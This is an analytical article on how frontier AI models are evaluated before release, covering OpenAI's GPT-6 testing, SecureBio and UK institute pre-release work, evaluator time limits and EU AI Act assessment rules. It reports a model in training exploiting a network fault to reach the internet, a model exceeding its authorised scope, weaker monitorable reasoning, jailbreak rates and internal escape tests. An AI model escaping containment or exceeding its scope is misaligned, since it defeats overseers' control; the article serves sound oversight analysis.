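On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for biology and cybersecurity, based largely on automated tests.

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology tests for High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology tests for Critical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated cyber tests | Six | Five | Five |
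| AI self-improvement tests | Five | Two | Two |
| Automated jailbreak tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert-led cyber assessment | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Outside evaluation | Yes | None reported | None reported |

The case for leaving out the expert cyber tests is fairly strong. On the new version of ExploitBench, Sol's best success rate was 5.5% and Luna solved nothing. In another test, models tried to break into 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally. Sol and Luna each succeeded once, while Astra succeeded ten times. Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High. The Safety Advisory Group judged this enough evidence to place both models below Critical.

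OpenAI's reason for exempting Luna from the Critical biology tests is less convincing. It skipped them because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. But OpenAI also noted that Luna may refuse more requests, including legitimate ones, and refusals can lower a biology score. OpenAI published separate scores for Astra that corrected for refusals, but only one score per test for Luna, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between Luna and Sol came from weaker knowledge. Luna's low cyber scores make exceptional biology ability unlikely, but running the four automated tests would have been an easy way to check.

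The outside tests of Astra's safeguards also don't show how well Sol and Luna are protected, because those models use the protections OpenAI developed for GPT-5.6. In an automated test of jailbreaks for severe biological dangers, Astra resisted 98.2% of attacks, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73%. After a successful jailbreak, other safeguards would still have to fail before a user got dangerous help.

A week later, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on Astra around the clock and can use a person's email, calendar and other tools. The product contained no new model, but OpenAI did use human red-teamers to test it. Internal and external testers posed as colleagues and online services to try to steal data or take control of the agents. They found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for approval, so OpenAI changed the instructions and retested some of the scenarios.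 The agents' new powers mattered more here than whether the model was new, which fits the framework's rule that a significant change in how people can use a model may require a new assessment.

### Gates before internal use and during training

OpenAI's framework focuses on tests before deployment, but because of Astra's cyber abilities, the company also required the model to pass alignment evaluations before its own employees could use it. These evaluations check whether the model stays within its instructions and respects restrictions. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company. It also paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

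Despite these measures, another incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

During that pause, OpenAI proposed an even earlier safety check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI doubts it can yet make one as rigorous for AI, because new and unexpected behaviour appears as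 models become more capable. It called the idea a long-term goal and said it was still writing the rules.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes continuous tests of the research systems, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape their isolation and reach the internet. Models can repeat such attacks far more often than human experts, but they may share blind spots with the model OpenAI wants to contain. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage, but does not promise that it always will.

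The new approach has already affected GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI says it held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike with the GPT-4o update, a behaviour problem stopped the launch. OpenAI does not appear to have published who ran the tests, how often the model exceeded that scope, or what result would allow its release.

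On 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds that all leading developers would have to meet before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Astra would have been a difficult case under such a rule. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's had, but released the model because it was also less likely to break safety restrictions in its own tests.

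## SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute: what outside experts can test in a few days

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under a standard that SecureBio helped write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that its most thorough tests take several weeks. Outside experts therefore have to decide which tests to leave out. SecureBio's work on OpenAI's 2026 models gives a good idea of what they can and can't cover in a few days.

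### Three biologists and 22 hours with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period of six weekdays. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests, but the model kept its trained refusals.

Three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total talking to the two checkpoints, or a little over seven hours each. The experts who tested GPT-4 had spent 10 to 40 hours each.

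SecureBio also used automated evaluations, but ran its four knowledge tests only on the later checkpoint. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions.

By talking with the model, the biologists learned things this score could not show. In one conversation, the model received a research aim and a set of samples and had to propose experiments. Its plan largely matched a real study that was still unpublished, so it probably hadn't just memorised the answer. In another, the model misread a scientific paper and kept defending its false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. A single test question about that paper would have recorded the mistake but missed the model's persistence, which could seriously mislead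 someone relying on the model.

SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request, offered a safer alternative, and then included much of what the tester had originally asked for. On one planning task it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points for useful content, so the refusal rate alone would have made the model look completely safe on that task.

Two of the biologists worked in fields where the model's trained refusals were so frequent that they found it hard to assess its knowledge. The biologists also noticed that harmless-sounding wording could weaken some refusals, but they did not systematically try to break the safeguards. SecureBio was therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

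### What helpful-only access added for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group on 26 June, OpenAI gave SecureBio several checkpoints and a helpful-only model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about evading biosecurity screening that the launch candidate refused to attempt. The helpful-only model got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, usually by finding a known method that a criminal would find inconvenient in practice. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it would not have learned that the model could do the task.

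GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's hardest knowledge test, which covers biology that only a handful of specialists know. It beat every human expert on each of the four knowledge tests. Biologists who worked with the model found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications, but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. This was their impression, not the result of an uplift study with a comparison group.

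The hardest knowledge test also shows why a pre-release score may not apply exactly to the released model. SecureBio puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%. The difference could come from changes to the model or from a different test set-up, but it would matter if a threshold lay between the two scores.

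SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards after the limited release had begun. The model refused about 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. This result came too late to affect the limited release, but OpenAI could still use it before giving more people access.

### Five days agreed, four received

OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for SecureBio to assess Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that it then received only four business days, or six calendar days including a weekend. Those four business days were a fifth of the 20 days mentioned in the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio's experts still found possible problems with an answer that had received full marks, so even a short expert review can be useful. But it provides little evidence about dangers the experts had no time to look for.

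AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of organisations that test AI. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and the forum updated the first version in December 2025, according to a reference in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

To apply the standard, SecureBio says it asks developers for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, as well as versions without filters or trained refusals. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio also discloses its funding and the dates of its access, and says when it thinks that access was insufficient.

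Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, and it gives them no power to delay a release. If a developer offers five days, the evaluator can refuse the work, or do less and disclose the shortfall, as SecureBio did for Astra.

The 20-day figure may be too high, since it comes from evaluators who have an interest in getting more time. It also covers many kinds of evaluation, and a team with its tests ready might need less. But OpenAI launched Astra before the UK AI Security Institute had finished its tests, so SecureBio was not the only evaluator that needed longer.

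### The workload of testing every leading model

OpenAI released five leading models between 5 February and 3 September 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. That period contains about 150 business days. A team that tested each model for 20 business days would spend 100 of those days on one developer and one field, such as biology. The table shows the total under other assumptions.

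| What one team tests | Business days needed, out of about 150 |
| --- | --- |
| Five OpenAI models, with one checkpoint each | 100 |
| The same five models, with two checkpoints each | 200 |
| Five models from each of two developers, with one checkpoint each | 200 |
| Five OpenAI models, with only the four days SecureBio had for Astra | 20 |

The two-checkpoint figure assumes that the team reuses no results from the first checkpoint.

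Another problem is that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 came out 28 days apart, which is 20 business days. A team that started testing GPT-5.4 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex would have finished just as GPT-5.4 came out, leaving OpenAI no time to fix anything. To finish earlier, the team would have had to start while still testing GPT-5.3-Codex.

The conversations would take up only a small part of the biologists' year. SecureBio held 22 hours of them with GPT-5.5 over six weekdays. At that rate, 20 business days would allow about 73 hours per model, or 367 hours for all five. Three biologists could do this in about three working weeks each. But they would have to work when the developer made a suitable version available, and they would also need time to check results, write reports and build harder tests as the old ones became too easy for the models.

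SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), and a bigger team could test several models at once. But SecureBio also works for governments. It has a three-year role in a European Commission project that includes developing biological evaluations and collecting human scores for comparison, and an earlier contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two developers planning releases for the same week could easily want the same virologists.

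Most virologists could not step in at short notice either. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, says people who understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity are rare, and it wants dedicated training for them. Evaluators may also need security checks before working with an unreleased model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists personnel vetting among the possible conditions of access, along with company-managed devices, activity logs and supervised sessions. A developer that gives an evaluator five days can't expect it to recruit and vet a new expert in that time.

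### When the model changes during testing

OpenAI gave SecureBio more time with GPT-6.2 Astra, a later flagship. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives this timeline:

- On 26 October, SecureBio got access to the model.
- On 30 October, it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated configurations of the launch candidate.
- On 13 November, SecureBio delivered its final report.
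- On 17 November, OpenAI released the model to the public.

SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report. That was still less than the AEF-1 figure, but it was enough time to report a problem and test OpenAI's response.

The problem was in the model's trained refusals. When OpenAI switched off the separate biology filters, an early variant rarely refused requests in the screening-evasion test, unlike earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. All the variants with the full public safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the fault was confined to one layer of protection. The fault would have mattered if someone had found a way around the filters.

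SecureBio had the updated configurations for only six weekdays before its final report. Its earlier results on the model's abilities still applied because all the variants used the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. If a developer changes the checkpoint late, evaluators may have to repeat the ability tests too.

SecureBio found the weak refusals within five weekdays and OpenAI responded a week later, which shows that a short first round can help. A developer could plan two short rounds with time for repairs in between, which might be more useful than one long round that ends just before launch.

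### The UK institute's three levels of testing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what the institute called a pilot approach, which rations expert time. The institute runs quick automated tests first, then follows up worrying or surprising results with slower tests that have more human involvement. It published the paper before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

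| Level | What testers do | What leads to it | Time for the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Automated evaluations in many areas | Starting point | A few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report |
| 2 | Some manual testing, including new attack strategies and limited expert red-teaming | Signs that a dangerous ability has increased | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies | A large jump in ability or worrying results at level 2 | Several weeks |

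By these estimates, the four days SecureBio had with Astra would be enough for automated tests but not for full expert red-teaming. More time might not be enough either, because the levels of testing are done in sequence. Dave Kasten of the evaluation group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A team that spent the first week on automated tests and the second on limited manual work might find a reason for full expert red-teaming just as the model came out.

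The complaint that testers get too little time predates Astra. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months.

To save time, the AI Security Institute designs and reviews its tests and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to a model, so staff can start as soon as the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer will release. This could give experts weeks instead of days, but nobody has established how similar the two versions must be for results from the proxy to apply to the released model.

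The institute's expert red-teamers either test whether a model can help with particular steps of a planned crime, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. Both approaches take so much effort that they usually test each scenario only once. A single good answer is weak evidence that a scenario is safe, which is why Microsoft's PyRIT repeats each prompt.

The biggest weakness of the three levels is that experts test in depth only when an earlier test gives them a reason. The institute acknowledges that a light test might miss an ability that a deeper one would find. An automated test that counted only refusals could make this error with a model like GPT-5.5, whose refusal contained part of an answer. As with Microsoft's low-rated products, a closer look at a few models that pass the first level would help show how often this happens.

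Governments have so far made more progress on shared rules for automated tests than for manual ones. The best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, covers only automated evaluations because they are easier to scale and run consistently. Manual testing still depends much more on the individual evaluator.

### A laboratory trial that outlasted its models

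Uplift studies are the slowest tests. The AI Security Institute considers it impractical to run them for every dangerous ability, because they take a long time and need careful design. For example, researchers ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had replaced the models it tested.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups of almost equal size, one working with language models and the other using the internet without them. The main outcome was whether a novice could complete a full series of biology tasks in the laboratory. In the group with language models, 5.2% succeeded (about four people), compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group.

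Because the numbers are so small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better. The trial therefore found no evidence that language models helped novices complete the whole series, but it could not rule out a substantial benefit. Researchers would have needed about 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many as the trial had, and all of them would have needed supervision and laboratory space.

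No developer could repeat such a trial for every version. The laboratory work alone took about three months, while OpenAI released GPT-5.4 four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex. But the results can remain useful after the models are out of date. The AI Security Institute uses human studies to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. If a new model does much better than the mid-2025 models on tests related to the trial, the old result is not good evidence that the new model gives novices little help, and developers have a reason to pay for another trial.

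### Why developers give outsiders so little time

Developers have some good reasons to give outside testers access late. According to the Frontier Model Forum, open-ended tests are most valuable on a model representative of the one the public will use, because an earlier version may have faults that the developer later removes. Outside tests also take money and staff time. The forum wants developers to share only the information an assessor needs, partly to protect trade secrets and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

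A helpful-only model may be the best version for testing dangerous abilities, but it may also be the hardest to share safely because it would be more dangerous if someone stole it. The forum says that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" and wants assessors to keep it secure. The AI Security Institute goes further, calling for a helpful-only version, the version intended for release, control over the safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model. SecureBio's experience with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol supports the institute's position.

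Cyber tests can also harm people outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations after misconfigured tests reached real organisations' systems. Stronger isolation makes testing safer, but evaluators may have to spend part of a short testing window setting it up. Before Astra's release, OpenAI planned to give outside testers guidance and security measures for examining its more dangerous abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

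These reasons explain why evaluators get access late and under strict conditions, but not why a developer couldn't wait another two weeks before launching. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Evaluators need access to do their work, and an organisation that refuses a five-day window may get no access at all. METR, which tested Claude Fable 5, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, although it takes no payment from them.

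The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend a full outside assessment for every model. It considers outside tests particularly valuable in three situations:

- The model is close to a capability threshold or has reached one.
- The developer is using a new kind of safeguard.
- The tests need highly specialised or classified knowledge.

For a model far from any threshold, the forum thinks outsiders may only need to confirm parts of the developer's work. They could rerun a few important tests, review the methods, or check whether the results support the developer's conclusions. For example, if a developer reported that a model had narrowly missed a threshold, an outside team could repeat only the tests behind that result.

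This would save many of the 100 days in the workload calculation, but it relies on the developer to judge correctly which models are far from a threshold. If the developer's tests missed a danger, outsiders who reran the same tests would probably miss it too. The forum also acknowledges that a review of methods won't reveal errors that appear only when someone runs the tests, and that reviewers who don't test a model by hand are less likely to find new ways to misuse it.

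Developers can also give outsiders longer access that does not depend on a launch date. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release. At about 20 working days a month, the new arrangement allows roughly 480 person-days. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. That work needs access to training records and to how models are used internally, which would be hard to examine in a few days before a launch. The arrangement does not give SecureBio's biologists more time with the next release.

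## European Union: full tests, lighter tests and outside assessors

The European Union's AI Act has two separate tier systems, one based on what a model can do and the other on what a product is for. The first covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the second covers high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification. In both systems, companies do much of the testing themselves. The Act requires an outside assessor only for certain biometric systems and regulated products. The rule that outsiders should test the most capable models comes from a voluntary code.

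### Law, promises and advice

The Act's higher tier for models covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risks are those that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the voluntary safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They also doubted that the computing threshold would stay suitable.

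Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It does not specify who must do the testing, how long it should take or which new versions need it. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in these details. Signing the Code is voluntary.

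| Rule or document | Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law for every company with a model in this tier | Evaluation and documented adversarial testing |
| Code of Practice | Promise by the companies that sign it | When to test, who tests and what to report |
| 20 business days for an evaluation | Example within the Code | How much time is appropriate for most evaluations |
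| Access Levels | Researchers' proposal | How much of a model evaluators should see |

Accounts of these rules often blur the differences. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes the 20 days as a requirement, although the Code gives the figure only as an example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rule on outside evaluators with the practices of eight developers, three of them Chinese. The comparison is useful, but the rule binds only companies that have signed the Code.

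A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it does so in another adequate way. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### When a lighter test is enough

Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company chooses the trigger points for these tests and must justify them in its safety framework. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, or new tools and abilities. The Code gives no figures, so one company could test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic once promised, and another could wait much longer. METR (2025) has published a template for such frameworks, but its trigger points are only advice.

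In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

| Event | What a signatory must do |
| --- | --- |
| The model reaches one of the company's own trigger points | Lighter-touch evaluation |
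| The company first puts the model on the EU market | Full assessment before release |
| The company plans a change that would materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable | Full assessment before the changed model reaches the market |
| An incident or new finding materially undermines those reasons | Full assessment within a reasonable time |
| Six months have passed since the last report on one of the company's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report, with some exceptions |

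The company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It can also skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similar to one it has already shown to be safe. A company that released models as quickly as OpenAI did in 2026 would rarely have a model that was still among its best at the six-month deadline, so the assessment before release matters more.

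The rules on updates cover problems that comparing two versions of a model would miss. Access to new tools, a serious incident with a similar model or a better evaluation method can each require an update. OpenAI's "dots" agents could have needed one because of new tools, even though they ran on an existing model. However, the company itself judges whether any of these has "materially undermined" its case for safety. Google DeepMind's current policy uses nearly the same test.

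A signatory's full assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is a stronger commitment than most companies had made in their own frameworks. The Code lists red-teaming as one suitable method but does not require it. Evaluation teams must know the subject. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work would indicate enough expertise.

Signatories report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must normally submit the Model Report by the day of release. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends its reasons for proceeding straight away. The company's own staff therefore decide whether the risks are acceptable for release, and the AI Office may not see the full test results until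 three weeks afterward.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

In a full assessment, signatories must have their own staff test the model. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless one of two exemptions applies. The evaluators need to know the subject, have experience of testing models and protect confidential information. They must not depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions.

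The evaluators should also get adequate time. The Code gives 20 days as an example, which it describes as appropriate for "most" risks and methods. SecureBio had far less time with GPT-6 Astra, only four business days. A company could argue that its case was unusual, but it would have to report to the AI Office what access and resources the evaluators received.

Under one exemption, a company can launch a model without an outside test if it starts looking for a qualified evaluator early and still can't find one. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that uses the exemption must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

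A public call followed by a 20-day evaluation would take 40 business days, or eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 only four weeks apart, so it would have had to start looking for evaluators for GPT-5.4 well before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Standing agreements with evaluators would avoid the delay. They would also make the exemption harder to use, because a company with a virologist under contract can't plausibly claim that none exists.

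The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
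- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

If GPT-5.6 Sol qualified as a reference model, for example, the weaker GPT-6 Luna would probably meet the benchmark condition for biological risks. OpenAI would still have to rule out refusals as the cause of Luna's low scores and check that Luna's safeguards were no weaker than Sol's. Claude Fable 5.1 would find it much harder to qualify with Fable 5 as the reference model, because it scored more than twice as high as Fable 5 on a test of scientific work.

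A reference model must normally have had a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without one, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less every year, because it only helps new models that are about as weak as a model from early 2025.

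The Code is less clear about whether a model that skipped outside tests can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up without any outsider noticing. Anthropic's current policy has the same weakness. The Code describes such a model as having "exempted" parts of the full assessment, which suggests that it may not qualify. The AI Office could remove the doubt by requiring the reference model to have had its own outside evaluation.

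### How much access is "appropriate"

Under the Code, evaluators are to get adequate access, but much of the detail depends on what counts as "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative method. Best practice is what companies in this tier accept at the time as the best way to assess risks, and the state of the art goes beyond it.

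Charnock and colleagues turn these three standards into Access Levels, abbreviated to AL:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn from the company | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, "best practice" | Ask questions and read answers, sometimes with filters or trained refusals removed | Basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
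| AL2, "state of the art" | Also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations | How the company ran its own tests and how well its filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full test reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the evaluators' results |

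With these levels of model access, a risk tier could determine how deeply outsiders can test, as well as who they are and how often they return. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, and experts with red-teaming transcripts could avoid repeating attacks the company had already tried. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so it had only the lowest level of access under this scheme. SecureBio's access to a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol also counts as the lowest level, even though that version revealed much more than the launch candidate.

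An evaluator with deeper access could leak weaknesses in the company's filters or work out part of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each account to the access the evaluator needs, and recording what the evaluator does.

The Access Levels are not part of the Code, and their match to its terms is disputable. The Code's definition of "appropriate" lists three ways to reach a goal, not three grades for three kinds of model. According to the Code's introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the terms correctly, signatories should usually offer AL2 and only exceptionally AL1.

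### What the Commission can test

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

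Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's answers are not enough to show whether it has complied, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can ask for access through the kind of software connection customers use, or for deeper access, including source code. The Act sets no schedule for these evaluations, and a company doesn't need to wait for one before launching a model.

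The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. SecureBio is already helping the Commission develop biological evaluations, but if SecureBio had tested a model for its developer, the Commission would need someone else to check that work.

### High-risk uses and who assesses them

The Act's other tier system depends on how AI is used, so it would apply even if models stopped improving. An AI system can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. It can be a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, or be such a product itself, as with some medical devices. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

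The provider's intended purpose decides whether a system falls under Annex III, according to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A system stays in the tier even if a person makes the final decision or the provider splits it into parts that each look harmless. But a general chatbot that its provider doesn't intend for hiring would fall outside the tier, even though a manager could paste applicants' CVs into it. Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews go further by also covering foreseeable misuse.

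Article 43 then determines who assesses the system before it goes on sale:

| System | Assessor |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics without such standards | A notified body |
| Regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

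Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), clarified the rule for products but changed it little. Adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically mean that a notified body must assess it. If the law on toys, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the AI stays in the high-risk tier when the manufacturer chooses this route. The manufacturer must still meet all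 the requirements for that tier.

### A recruitment tool and a face-recognition system

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Employment is an Annex III area, so the tool is high-risk even if a recruiter reads the ranking and makes every decision. The company assesses the tool without an outside assessor. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy, human oversight and security, then declares that the tool complies.

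The company must test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. This favours a fixed test, such as checking whether equally qualified men and women get similar rankings. A nurse might notice that the tool marks down people who took a break to care for a relative, but the Act doesn't require the company to have a nurse try it.

Now suppose another company sells software that identifies people from casino cameras, so that staff can turn away gamblers who have banned themselves. This counts as remote biometric identification, so the company has to use a notified body if no harmonised standards or substitute rules exist. The notified body first reviews the company's quality management and documents. It can demand more tests, and it runs its own if the company's results don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of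 checking have failed. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before it needs renewal.

If suitable standards appear and the company applies them in full, it can assess the next system itself. The software might be just as dangerous, but the company would have a detailed specification to check it against. For similar reasons, the draft of IEC 61508 recommends a more independent assessor for designs that lack standardisation.

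When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. The Commission is responsible for outside assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises, which generally include those built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model.

### When a change forces a new assessment

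A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

If the recruitment company planned monthly retraining from the start and described it in the technical documents, the retraining would not require a new assessment. Replacing the language model inside the tool might require one if the company had not planned the change and it affected the tool's accuracy. Selling the tool to help decide which nurses to dismiss would require a new assessment because it would change the tool's purpose. The recruitment company would do any new assessment itself, but the casino company would have to go back to a notified body.

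A customer that substantially modifies a system can become its provider and take over these duties. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments then require the original provider to share technical documents and known failures with the new provider, and to give it technical access for testing.

None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the biometric standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

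A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although the rules are stricter for systems for public authorities. A recruitment company could therefore launch a tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without an assessment. This gives providers a reason not to redesign a tool, even when the changes would make it safer.

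### Tiers by ability and tiers by use

| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the tier | The model's abilities, with training compute as a guide | The intended purpose |
| Who tests | The company and, under the voluntary Code, outside evaluators | The provider or, in some cases, a notified body |
| What leads to a new assessment | A material change in the case for safety or, for the best models, six months | A substantial modification |
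| Can an outsider block the release? | Not routinely, though the Commission can intervene | Yes, if the system needs a notified body's certificate |

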